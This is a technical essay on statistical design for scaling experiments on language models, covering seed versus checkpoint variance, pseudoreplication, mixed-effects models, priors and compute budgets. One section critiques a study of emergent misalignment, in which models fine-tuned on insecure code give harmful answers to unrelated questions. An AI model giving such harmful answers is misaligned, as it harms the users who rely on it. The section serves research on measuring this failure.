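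They trained eight encoders with different seeds and kept the language model's seed fixed. Then they took one encoder and trained language models on it with eight different seeds. To measure the randomness that seeds don't control, they also repeated one training run eight times with identical seeds. They subtracted that variance from the encoder's share.

| Test | Standard deviation from encoder seeds | Standard deviation from language-model seeds |
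|---|---|---|
| Telling real words from invented ones | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Picking a story's ending over a random one | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Picking a story's ending over a plausible wrong one | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Average of the first three | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The figures are in percentage points. The encoder accounts for 67 to 98% of the variance, depending on the test. If a researcher trained eight language models on a single encoder, the standard error computed for their average score would be 0.27/√8, or about 0.1 points. For a claim about the whole recipe, including the encoder, the typical error would be about 0.76 points, nearly eight times as large. Training each of the eight language models on a different encoder would reduce it to about 0.28 points.

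The proportions may well differ in reinforcement learning. The language models here started from scratch, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the checkpoint itself, and the randomness of sampled answers probably makes later training noisier. Higuchi and colleagues also assume that the two sources add up without interacting, and they split the variance fully for only one recipe. Across five versions of the encoder recipe, the encoder's standard deviation on the average score ranged from 0.73 to 1.63 points. The checkpoint may matter less in some settings, since the PolyPythias runs mostly followed the same course whatever the pretraining seed. Still, an analysis of later-training seeds alone treats the checkpoint's contribution as zero, which is not a safe assumption.

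### Why the sizes are the independent units

The argument for treating a ladder of five sizes as five observations, however many runs it has, rests on four premises:

1. All reinforcement learning runs at one size start from the same base checkpoint and use the same settings.
2. Anything peculiar to that checkpoint, or to how well the settings suit it, appears in every one of those runs.
3. Further runs at that size therefore repeat the peculiarity and can't average it out.
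4. A claim about size in general has to hold for other checkpoints that someone might have trained at the same sizes.

It follows that for such a claim the independent units are the k sizes and not the k × n runs.

In ecology, ignoring this kind of variation is called pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments are not replicated, even if the samples are, or when the replicates are not independent. Hurlbert found the error in 27% of the 176 experimental studies reviewed, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. An ecologist who takes fifty soil samples from one burnt field and fifty from one unburnt field has a hundred samples but only two fields. If the fields differed before the fire, that difference will be present in all hundred samples. On a ladder,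 the base checkpoint corresponds to the field and each run to a soil sample.

Fitting a line to all the runs as if they were independent produces too many false positives. If a ladder has five sizes, each double the last, with three seeds per size, σ and τ both equal to 2 points, and no true trend, the fit will find a "significant" slope 19% of the time instead of 5%. With ten seeds per size, the rate rises to 45%. Extra seeds raise the false positive rate because they shrink the reported standard error while barely reducing the real error.

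A simple valid analysis is to average the runs at each size and fit the line to the five averages. If every size has the same number of seeds, the slope does not change, but the test has 3 degrees of freedom instead of 13, and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 2.16. The false-alarm rate returns to 5% if the deviations are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

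Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, recommend either this averaging or a multilevel model (another name for a mixed-effects model) for the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers often take many measurements from one neuron. They prefer the model because it uses all the available information and gives the greatest statistical power. They also explain why a separate adjustment for each cluster won't work when all its measurements share one condition. On a ladder with five sizes, fitting a separate height for each size would match the means perfectly and leave nothing to estimate a slope from.

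Twenty years after his first paper, Hurlbert noted that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. A ladder allows a valid test of size even though it has no replicates of any size, because the scatter of the sizes around the line takes the place of replication at each size. This requires the true trend to be roughly straight. If the behaviour jumps at some size, the jump ends up in u along with the quirks of the checkpoints. A single model family gives no way to tell the two apart, but a second would help.

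### These models, or size in general

The main objection to counting u as error is that many experimenters care only about the checkpoints that exist. A company choosing between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models of one family wants to know which will behave better after its own training, so the quirks of those two checkpoints are part of what it wants to compare. For this purpose, the standard error should include only seed noise and evaluation noise.

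The objection is correct, and it means that a ladder can answer two questions:

- Do these particular models differ after this training? The error in the mean at each size is σ²/n, plus evaluation noise, and more seeds reduce it.
- Does size change the behaviour in general? The error also includes τ², and only more sizes or more checkpoints reduce its effect.

In the example with five sizes and three seeds, the standard error of the slope is 0.37 points per doubling for these five models and 0.73 for size in general. A slope of 1 point per doubling would therefore be fairly convincing as a description of the five models but weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

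Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between a model "artifact" and the procedure that produced it. Aarts and colleagues make the related statistical point that treating clusters as fixed limits the conclusions to the clusters in the study. In the OXRL ladder, the 3-billion-parameter model clearly did worse than the 1.5-billion one under strict matching, and the drop matters to anyone deploying those two checkpoints with that scoring. But it is very little evidence that models generally get worse at maths between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

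A claim about size in general needs τ², even though nobody drew the checkpoints at random from a population. Such a claim covers models beyond the ones at hand, so anyone making it has to say how far those models might depart from the trend. Leaving τ² out amounts to saying that they wouldn't depart from it at all. The more philosophical version of the objection, that τ² describes a population that doesn't exist, has some merit because developers choose their recipes deliberately and probably discard pretraining runs that go badly.

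### Resampling nested seeds

If a researcher has several base checkpoints at one size, the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues is a straightforward way to get a realistic error estimate. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling, with replacement, from the data already collected. For each resample, the Multi-Bootstrap draws a set of pretraining seeds and, separately, a set of test examples. If each checkpoint has several later-training runs, the researcher averages over them within the checkpoint, then computes the score for the whole draw. The spread of these scores over a thousand resamples approximates the error in the original score.

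They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with text in which the pronouns had been swapped. One continued pretraining the existing 25 checkpoints on this text, and the other pretrained 25 new ones on it from scratch. The bias correlation was 0.064 lower with the second method. Resampling both the checkpoints and the 60 occupations in the test gave a p-value of 0.13. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling only the checkpoints gave 0.005, which would suggest a clear improvement but ignores the limited test set.

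Pairing can remove part of the checkpoint's influence. When Sellam and colleagues compared each original checkpoint with its own continued version, whatever had made a checkpoint unusually biased was present in both versions. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). The equivalent on a ladder is to subtract the base model's score from the trained model's.

That works only if the checkpoints respond to training in the same way, and they may not. In OXRL, DPO improved the strict score by 14.4, 17.9, 3.8 and 8.0 points at the four sizes, so the 3-billion model still stands out after the subtraction. Aarts and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring such variation in the effect can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to between 20% and 50%.

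The Multi-Bootstrap doesn't help with an ordinary ladder, which has one checkpoint per size. Drawing with replacement from a single checkpoint returns the same checkpoint every time, so the estimated variation between checkpoints would be zero. Even three or four checkpoints per size would be far too few for the method's guarantee, which holds only for large numbers of seeds and test examples.

### A correlation across 13 models

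Using many different models gives more independent units but can introduce a new problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, nearly always with two seeds, and measured severity as the difference between the two copies' scores on a 10-point alignment scale.

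Severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67, p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein averaged over seeds first and treated the 13 models as the units, which avoids the usual pseudoreplication. More seeds would not have helped much, because seed noise accounts for only about a fifth of the models' variance around the fitted line on a logarithmic size axis.

The 13 models are still not 13 independent draws. Three pairs consist of a base model and a further-trained version of it, so there are at most ten separate pretraining runs. Models within a family also share data and methods. Family is confounded with size, because the two largest models, with 671 billion parameters each, are both DeepSeek models, and the set contains no smaller DeepSeek model. Anything else that makes DeepSeek models susceptible will therefore look like an effect of size.

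The severities that Schreiber and Goldstein list for each model have a correlation of about 0.75 with the logarithm of model size and a slope of 0.39 scale points per doubling. Giving each family its own intercept, and treating GPT-4o as a family of one, lowers the slope to 0.22, with a p-value of about 0.12. The pattern is inconsistent even within the Llama family. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, severity rises from 0.07 to 1.53 in the base models but falls from 0.20 to −0.02 in the models trained to follow instructions.

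The correlation also depends heavily on a few large models. Without the two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o, it falls to about 0.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.15. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and the 200 billion parameters used here is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as 671 billion, although it uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 70-billion Llama models use. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models or family effects might explain the correlation, but their conclusion that size "strongly predicts" severity is too confident.

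When the 12 open models were trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation with size was 0.90. This second result makes it unlikely that noise in the code experiment produced the pattern. But both experiments used the same models, so a peculiarity of the DeepSeek checkpoints could appear in both, and the second experiment is not a fresh sample for a claim about size.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein used a rule of thumb to set it for each open model. They found that misalignment tends to appear late, after the model has largely learned the task. When they cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default, the severity of its misalignment fell from 2.38 to 0.56. If the rule sets rates that are relatively too high for large models, those models will overtrain more and look more susceptible.

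The finding is solid at the extremes for these particular checkpoints and this recipe. DeepSeek-V3.1 had severities of 3.06 and 4.42 with its two seeds, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had −0.28 and 0.28. Someone about to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1 has good reason to check for misalignment. The study is suggestive evidence that larger models are more susceptible in general, and much weaker evidence for its proposed threshold near 200 billion parameters.

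## The mixed-effects model for a size ladder

Seed noise and size-level deviations both blur a trend, and a mixed-effects model estimates their variances together with the slope. The score of the run with seed j at size i is

y_ij = α + βx_i + u_i + e_ij,

where i runs over the k sizes and j over the n seeds at each size. The terms on the right are:

- α, the height of the trend line at x = 0, which is 1 billion parameters in the example below.
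- βx_i, the slope times the size on the logarithmic axis.
- u_i, the size-level deviation, which all n runs at that size share, with variance τ².
- e_ij, the deviation of a single run from the true mean at its size, with variance σ².

α and β are fixed effects, meaning unknown constants that the analyst estimates directly. u and e are random: the analyst treats them as draws from distributions with mean zero and estimates their variances. The usual assumption is that both are normal and independent of each other. Evaluation noise has no term of its own here. If the test is noisy, its variance v becomes part of the variance of e, which changes the meaning of σ² but not the test of the slope.

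Aarts and colleagues use the same equation for measurements on neurons, with genotype in place of size. They summarise the two variances with the intraclass correlation, τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is the share of the variance around the line that is common to all runs at the same size. If it is 0, the runs are independent, and if it is 1, a second seed adds no information.

### Testing the slope with size means

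Let ȳ_i be the average of the n runs at size i. Its variance around the line is τ² + σ²/n, because averaging shrinks the run deviations but not u_i.

The least-squares slope through the means is

b = Σ(x_i − x̄)ȳ_i / S, with S = Σ(x_i − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the x values. Its variance is (τ² + σ²/n)/S. For five sizes, each double the last, S is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.

In a balanced ladder, which has the same number of seeds at every size, the mixed-effects model gives exactly this slope. Runs at one size share the same x, so differences among them provide no information about the slope, and the size means get equal weight because they have equal variances. The standard error depends on the variances only through the sum τ² + σ²/n, which the analyst estimates directly by adding up the squared gaps between the size means and the fitted line and dividing by k − 2. If the true slope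 is zero, b divided by its standard error follows the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The full model gives the same t whenever its estimate of τ² is above zero.

For the slope of a balanced ladder, averaging therefore neither makes estimates overconfident nor reduces power, so some common advice against it doesn't apply here. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with mixed-effects models, which it calls hierarchical. It warns that averaging before the analysis removes variance and leads to overconfident estimates, and Aarts and colleagues expect averaging to reduce power. The full model is worth fitting when sizes have different numbers of seeds, when the data are pass/fail answers, or when the experimenter wants separate estimates of τ and σ to plan the next ladder.

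### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter trains models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters with three seeds each, scores each run as a percentage, and finds that the variance among runs of the same size averages 4.

| Parameters | x | Mean of three runs | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 10 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 billion | 1 | 14 | 12.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 12 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
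| 8 billion | 3 | 18 | 17.6 | +0.4 |
| 16 billion | 4 | 21 | 20.2 | +0.8 |

The average of the means is 15 and the average x is 2. The slope is (−2×10 − 1×14 + 0×12 + 1×18 + 2×21)/10 = 26/10 = 2.6 points per doubling, and the intercept is 15 − 2×2.6 = 9.8. The squared gaps between the means and the fitted line add up to 12.4. Dividing by the 3 degrees of freedom gives 4.13, so the standard error of the slope is √(4.13/10) = 0.64. The t value is 2.6/0.64 = 4.0, and p is about 0.03.

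Subtracting the part due to seeds from 4.13 gives an estimate for τ² of 4.13 − 4/3 = 2.8. τ is therefore about 1.7 points, compared with 2 points for σ, and the intraclass correlation is 0.41. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the usual fitting method, gives the same estimate of τ². Plain maximum likelihood divides the squared gaps by 5 instead of 3, which lowers the estimate to 1.1 and raises t to 5.2. When there are few sizes, it therefore helps to check which method the software uses.

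The model also improves the estimates for individual sizes. Part of the 3-point gap at 4 billion parameters is probably due to seed variation, and the fraction to keep is τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), here 0.68. The best estimate of the true mean at that size is therefore about 13, not 12. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate for each size also uses some information from the other sizes.

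Two other analyses of the same 15 runs give the same slope with smaller standard errors.

| Analysis | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | t | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five size means | 0.64 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| 15 runs as independent | 0.44 | 13 | 5.8 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Seed noise only | 0.37 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.8 to 3.4 |

The last row is right for a claim about these five checkpoints, and the first row is right for a claim about size in general. Treating the 15 runs as independent is wrong for both claims, because it mixes the two kinds of variance in proportions that depend on the number of seeds. It also lowers the p-value from 0.03 to below 0.0001.

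### Testing whether the deviations are real

An experimenter might hope to justify the 15-run analysis by testing whether τ is zero. The lack-of-fit test compares the scatter of the size means around the line with the scatter that seeds alone would produce:

F = n × (sum of squared gaps)/(k − 2) ÷ (variance within sizes) = 3 × 4.13 / 4 = 3.1.

The F test gives p = 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. With 3 and 10 degrees of freedom, F would have to exceed 3.7. Dropping u for this reason would be a mistake, because the estimate of τ is nearly as large as σ. If the true variances equal the estimates, a ladder of this design gives a significant F only 36% of the time.

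In *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?*, Lee and Hancock (2026) point out that a non-significant test for clustering is not evidence that clustering is negligible. They propose that the analyst choose the largest intraclass correlation that would be harmless and ignore the grouping only if a 95% upper confidence bound on the correlation lies below that value. The bound can be computed because F/(1 + nτ²/σ²) follows a known F distribution whatever the true variances are. With a fitted slope, that distribution has k − 2 and k(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

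In the example, the upper bound on τ is about 3 times σ, or 6 points, and the upper bound on the intraclass correlation is 0.90. To bring the latter bound below 0.05, a cutoff researchers often use for treating the correlation as harmless, F would have to be below 0.13. That would happen only 6% of the time even if τ were zero. A ladder of five sizes with three seeds per size can therefore almost never show that u is negligible, so u should stay in the model by default.

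### Seeds are nested within sizes

Seeds are usually nested within sizes, even though experimenters often reuse the labels 0, 1 and 2 at every size, which makes the data look like a grid of sizes by seeds. Runs of different sizes with the same label usually have little in common, because a larger model has weight matrices of different shapes and the same stream of random numbers fills them differently. Zhao and colleagues, who studied results that fall into two clusters, note that the starting weights from one seed have no meaningful relation between sizes. When seeds are nested in this way, e_ij needs no link between runs with the same label.

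Connecting points with the same seed label across model sizes can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count, the scores for seed 93 jumped suddenly as size increased, while those for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line. At each size, a run landed in either the good or the bad cluster, and a label shows a jump where its runs happened to switch clusters between two sizes. The two patterns therefore don't indicate two kinds of seed.

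The labels do mean something if the seed also fixes the order of the training data and every size uses the same data. Seed 0 then presents the same problems in the same order to all five models. If some orders are better than others at every size, the seeds are partly crossed with size, and the model needs another term:

y_ij = α + βx_i + u_i + w_j + e_ij,

where w_j is the effect of data order j. Its variance, ω², used to be part of the variance within sizes.

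In a balanced ladder, every size mean contains the same average of the w's. This average moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the test on the size means still holds. Only the estimate of τ² changes, because the experimenter should no longer subtract the shared part of the seed variance. If 1 of the 4 units of within-size variance came from data order, the estimate of τ² would be 4.13 − 3/3 = 3.1 instead of 2.8.

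The cancellation fails when sizes have unequal numbers of seeds. Suppose the 16-billion model has only seed 0 and the smaller models have seeds 0, 1 and 2. If order 0 happens to be a good one, it raises the score at 16 billion by its full effect but each smaller model's mean by only a third of it, which makes the slope too steep. The analyst should then include w_j in the model. To see whether w_j matters, one can subtract each size's mean from its runs and test whether some seeds are consistently above average across sizes, using an F test with n − 1 and (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom. The test requires a complete grid.

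A shared data order probably matters most for methods that learn from a fixed set of examples, such as DPO in Li's experiments. In reinforcement learning, each model learns from its own sampled answers, which soon differ between sizes even when the models see the problems in the same order.

### When the estimate of τ² is zero

With few sizes, the means can lie closer to the line than expected from seed noise alone. Subtraction then gives a negative τ², and software reports zero, often with a "singular fit" warning. Even when τ equals σ, this happens in 14% of ladders with five sizes and three seeds each, and in 37% of ladders with three sizes. A zero estimate is therefore poor evidence that the true τ is zero.

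It can also make the result look much more certain. If the mean at 4 billion parameters in the example were 13.8 instead of 12, the slope would still be 2.6, the estimate of τ² would be 0.06, and the 95% interval would be 2.6 ± 1.19. Raising that mean by another 0.2, to 14, would reduce the estimate of τ² to zero. u would then drop out of the model, and the software could treat the 15 runs as independent. That would increase the degrees of freedom from 3 to 13 and narrow the interval by a third, to 2.6 ± 0.78.

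Two common corrections are meant to find suitable degrees of freedom. The Satterthwaite method estimates the uncertainty in the slope's estimated variance and uses a t distribution that matches it. The Kenward–Roger method also enlarges the standard error to account for error in the estimated variances. In a balanced ladder with a positive τ², both give k − 2, so they are mainly useful when the numbers of seeds differ. Neither helps if the software has first removed u from the model, so analysts should check the degrees of freedom in the output. A value near the number of runs means the analysis treats runs as the independent units.

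The safest remedy is to use the regression on size means, with k − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the estimate of τ². A cautious analyst can also set the minimum standard error to √(σ²/(nS)), the value implied by seed noise alone. With the mean of 14, this gives an interval of 2.6 ± 1.16.

### Fewer than five sizes

Ecologists disagree about whether a grouping variable with fewer than five levels should be a random effect. Opponents argue that so few groups can't support an estimate of the variance between them. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* recommends at least five groups and warns that with fewer, the variance estimate may collapse to zero. Analysts who follow this rule usually give each group its own fixed effect instead.

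Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, replies that the rule's sources are about estimating the variance, whereas most ecologists want to estimate the slopes. Gomes simulated 90,000 datasets of tree heights at 3, 5 or 10 sites. The models underestimated the variance between sites, especially with few sites, but their estimates of the effects of sunlight and carnivores were unbiased. The 95% intervals for these effects covered the true values about 95% of the time, though somewhat less often in the smallest datasets. Gomes concludes that fewer than five levels may be acceptable when the variance itself is not of interest.

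Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) reach a similar view in *Fixed or random?*, using simulations of plants on two to eight mountains. They advise starting with a random effect regardless of the number of mountains and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular.

The reassuring results don't carry over to a size ladder. Sunlight and temperature vary within a site or mountain, so an analyst can compare plants in the same place, and differences between places cancel. On a ladder, all runs at one size have the same parameter count, so an analyst can't compare different parameter counts within a size. The variance between sizes therefore adds directly to the slope's standard error and can't be dismissed as a nuisance. Switching to fixed effects, as advised, fails too, because fitting a separate intercept for every size leaves no information for estimating the slope.

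In the simulations by Oberpriller and colleagues that most resemble a size ladder, the effect of temperature differed between mountains, so the mountains are the independent units for estimating the average effect. Leaving the mountains out of the analysis produced false positives about 20% of the time when the effect varied little between mountains and 80% when it varied a lot. Even the correct model had a false-positive rate of around 10% in datasets with singular fits, compared with 1 to 3% in the others. These results support keeping the random effect with three or four sizes and being wary when its variance is estimated as zero.

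Keeping it makes the 95% interval very wide when there are only three sizes, because they leave one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. Two sizes leave none, so no analysis can separate the effect of size from anything else that differs between the models. *AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) tested whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation shift its later ones. The standardised shift was −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for GPT-5.2, and Sid-Ali calls this step "the credible scaling signal". The difference may well be real, but the two models belong to different generations, and we can't tell from two models alone whether size is the reason.

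### Priors on τ

A Bayesian analysis avoids a zero estimate by averaging over all plausible values of τ. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the data, to get a posterior distribution. With few sizes, the prior strongly influences the posterior.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) illustrates the problem with data on coaching programmes for a school test. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools, which treats all values as equally plausible, worked well with eight schools, but with only the first three it gave substantial probability to unrealistically large values. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, removed most of that upper tail. Gelman recommends this kind of prior when there are fewer than about five groups.

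A uniform prior on τ needs at least three groups to give a proper posterior, and Gelman notes that estimating regression predictors may raise that minimum. On a ladder of k sizes the minimum is four, because fitting the line takes two of the k degrees of freedom. The likelihood then falls like 1/τ^(k − 2) for large τ, which has a finite integral only if k − 2 > 1. A ladder with five sizes has one more than the minimum.

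The table shows how much the prior matters in the worked example, taking σ as known to be 2 points.

| Prior on τ, in points | 95% interval for the slope | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.5 to 3.7 | 0.01% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 3 | 0.8 to 4.4 | 0.8% |
| Uniform | −0.5 to 5.7 | 3.5% |

A positive slope is likely under all three priors, but whether the interval excludes zero depends on which prior is used. An experimenter should fit the model with at least two defensible priors and report every result. If the results disagree, the ladder has too few sizes to show whether the slope differs from zero without outside knowledge of τ.

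Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy as a default prior for scale parameters such as τ. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal with scale 1, which makes sense only for suitably standardised data. On a percentage scale, this prior implies that τ is almost certainly below 2 points, which is hard to defend when Li's strict scores include a deviation of 36. For analysts who want a single best estimate of τ, the post suggests priors that keep the estimate away from zero. Gelman advises against inverse-gamma priors with tiny parameters, once a common default, because they concentrate near zero and the results depend heavily on the exact parameters.

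*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) calls a prior that deliberately favours small variances "conservative". The label makes sense when wrongly reporting variation between groups is the more serious mistake. For the slope of a ladder, a prior that favours larger variances is more cautious, because underestimating τ makes a trend look more certain than it is.

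The same concern applies to the priors in HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues set on the log-odds scale. One analysis compares a model's accuracy in coding and reasoning, and gives the spread between these domains a half-normal prior with scale 0.1. The estimated accuracies are 47% and 84%, so each domain is about 0.9 log-odds from their midpoint, nine times the prior's scale. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior in estimating the two accuracies. But on a ladder with five sizes, the same prior would pull τ towards values below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points near 50% accuracy.

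### Unequal variance between seeds

If runs vary more at some sizes than at others, σ² becomes σ_i² and the mean at size i has variance τ² + σ_i²/n_i, where n_i is the number of seeds at that size and can differ between sizes. The best estimate of the slope weights each mean by the inverse of its variance. If the 16-billion model in the example had only one run, still scoring 21, and τ² and σ² stayed the same, the variance of its mean would be 6.8 instead of 4.13 and its weight would be 61% of the others'. The slope would be 2.5 with a standard error of 0.71. The weights change little because τ² is the same at every size, however many seeds it has.

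Estimating each σ_i separately from three runs does more harm than good, because a size whose scores happened to agree would get far too much weight. A better option is to make log σ_i linear in x, which adds only one parameter. Another is to treat the σ_i as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the rest. Gelman does this for nine standard deviations in an agricultural experiment, and the estimates become much more precise.

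Neither option is enough when the shape of the distribution changes with size. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights 80 times and retrained them on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter runs scored around 25% or higher. A larger σ at the smaller size would describe the extra spread but centre the distribution on scores few runs get.

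### Pass/fail answers

When the data are right and wrong answers, the analyst can model them directly instead of first turning them into percentages. Let p_ijq be the probability that the run with seed j at size i solves question q. A binomial mixed-effects model is

log(p_ijq / (1 − p_ijq)) = α + βx_i + u_i + e_ij + d_q,

where d_q describes how easy question q is. Every run answers the same questions, so questions are crossed with sizes and seeds. The slope is now in log-odds per doubling. A slope of 0.1 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy and 0.9 near 90%. It applies to a given question, and the average accuracy over questions of very different difficulty changes less. Evaluation noise no longer needs a separate subtraction, because the binomial distribution accounts for the chance involved in each answer.

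A claim about size has only five independent units, however many questions the models answer, so the regression should include u and e. If the worked example used 1,000 questions, an ordinary logistic regression would treat the 15,000 answers as independent and give an inflated t value of about 13.

Question effects help separate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, a distinction much like the one between five particular checkpoints and size in general. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes this separation with mixed-effects models fitted to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic questions. In the fitted models, however, answers to the same question were more consistent for the table problems, and scores varied more between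 questions. For a claim about new questions, a ladder analysis should also let the slope vary by question, since some questions may become easier with size much faster than others.

In agentic tests, many tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues found this on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks, running each task about ten times per setting. They replaced the binomial model with a beta-binomial one, in which success rates vary from task to task beyond what the other terms explain. This change is sensible but doesn't replace e_ij, because separate deviations for each task average out over many tasks, whereas a bad training seed can lower a model's success on most of them at once.

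Hierarchical models have done well in direct comparisons on evaluation data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On an agentic benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. But one rule in HiBayES is unsafe for ladders. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent when the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely within the wider one. Few seeds make intervals wide, so two sizes could count as equivalent simply because one had too few runs.

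These evaluation studies mostly repeat tests on existing language models rather than retraining them, so anyone adapting their code to a ladder has to add terms for training seed and size. They also have to judge carefully which grouping matters most. Sid-Ali fitted a model with effects for 12 language models and 63 questions, which accounted for 2.6% and 6.6% of the variance. Using the larger share and about 133 results per question, Sid-Ali reduced 8,387 results to an effective sample size of 8,387/(1 + 132 × 0.066), or about 870. But each language model contributed about 700 results on average, and the same formula with the language models' 2.6% share gives about 440. For a claim about language models in general, the grouping by language model matters more, despite its smaller share of the variance, because its groups are larger.

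### Curvature

A straight line may be the wrong shape, and the linear model then puts the curvature into u. The analyst can add a squared term:

y_ij = α + βx_i + γ(x_i − x̄)² + u_i + e_ij,

where γ measures how quickly the slope changes. Centring the square on x̄ leaves the estimate of β unchanged when the sizes are evenly spaced and have equal numbers of seeds, so β is still the average slope over the ladder.

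In the worked example γ is 0.43, so the fitted curve rises by about 0.9 points per doubling at the smallest model and 4.3 at the largest. But the standard error of γ is 0.59 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 3.0. The data are therefore consistent with a trend that steepens, flattens or stays straight. The extra term also uses one of the three remaining degrees of freedom. The t value for β falls from 4.0 to 3.7, and its p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.07.

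With five sizes, experimenters should therefore decide before seeing the results whether to include curvature. Choosing the straight line afterwards because it gives the smaller p-value would produce more false positives. A curve is worth the lost degree of freedom when there is good reason to expect one, such as scores near 100% on the largest models. In that case, switching to log-odds may straighten the trend without using another parameter.

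## Dividing a fixed budget between sizes and seeds

More seeds reduce only the part of the slope's variance that comes from σ², while more sizes also average out τ². To find the best split, an experimenter can write the slope's variance in terms of the number of runs at each size and minimise it for a fixed total budget. The simplest case has two sizes and no size-level deviation (τ = 0).

### Two sizes with seed noise only

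Let the sizes lie Δ doublings apart, with n₁ runs at the smaller and n₂ at the larger, and let one run cost c₁ or c₂ units of compute. The slope is the difference between the two means divided by Δ, so its variance is

σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/Δ²,

and the budget is C = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂. One more unit of compute at size i buys 1/c_i of a run, and each extra run there lowers σ²/n_i by about σ²/n_i². The unit therefore lowers the total by σ²/(n_i²c_i). If this gain were larger at one size, moving compute there would help, so at the best split the two gains are equal:

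n₁²c₁ = n₂²c₂, or n₂/n₁ = √(c₁/c₂).

The number of seeds at each size should therefore be proportional to 1/√cost. The standard error of the slope is then σ(√c₁ + √c₂)/(Δ√C).

If the compute for a run is proportional to N, a run at 16 billion parameters takes 16 times as much as one at 1 billion, and the rule gives four runs at 1 billion for each run at 16 billion. The larger model still uses four fifths of the compute. Using equal numbers of seeds at the two sizes instead makes the standard error only 17% larger for the same total compute.

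The rule applies only to estimating the slope, and other goals lead to other splits. A c-optimal design minimises the variance of one chosen combination of parameters, such as the slope. A D-optimal design minimises the joint uncertainty in all the parameters, here the height and slope of the line. Harman and Benková (2014) work out a two-point D-optimal example in *Approximate D-optimal Experimental Design with Simultaneous Size and Cost Constraints*. When only the total budget limits the experiment, both points get an equal share of it, so the number of runs at each point is inversely proportional to the compute per run. If a large run uses 16 times the compute of a small one, the design has sixteen small runs for each large one. An experimenter who uses standard design software should check which criterion it optimises.

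If the variance between seeds differs between sizes, the same argument implies that the number of seeds at each size should be proportional to σ_i/√c_i. Dette and Holland-Letz (2009), in *A Geometric Characterization of c-Optimal Designs for Heteroscedastic Regression*, study c-optimal designs with unequal variances and stress that such a design requires guessing the unknown parameters before the experiment. On a ladder, this guess can greatly change how many seeds each size gets. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on four Llama 3 models, again with three runs each. The standard deviation across runs rose from 0.75 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 4.22 at 70 billion. If these estimates are accurate, the ladder needs only 1.5 runs at 1 billion for each run at 70 billion, compared with 8.4 if the variances were equal.

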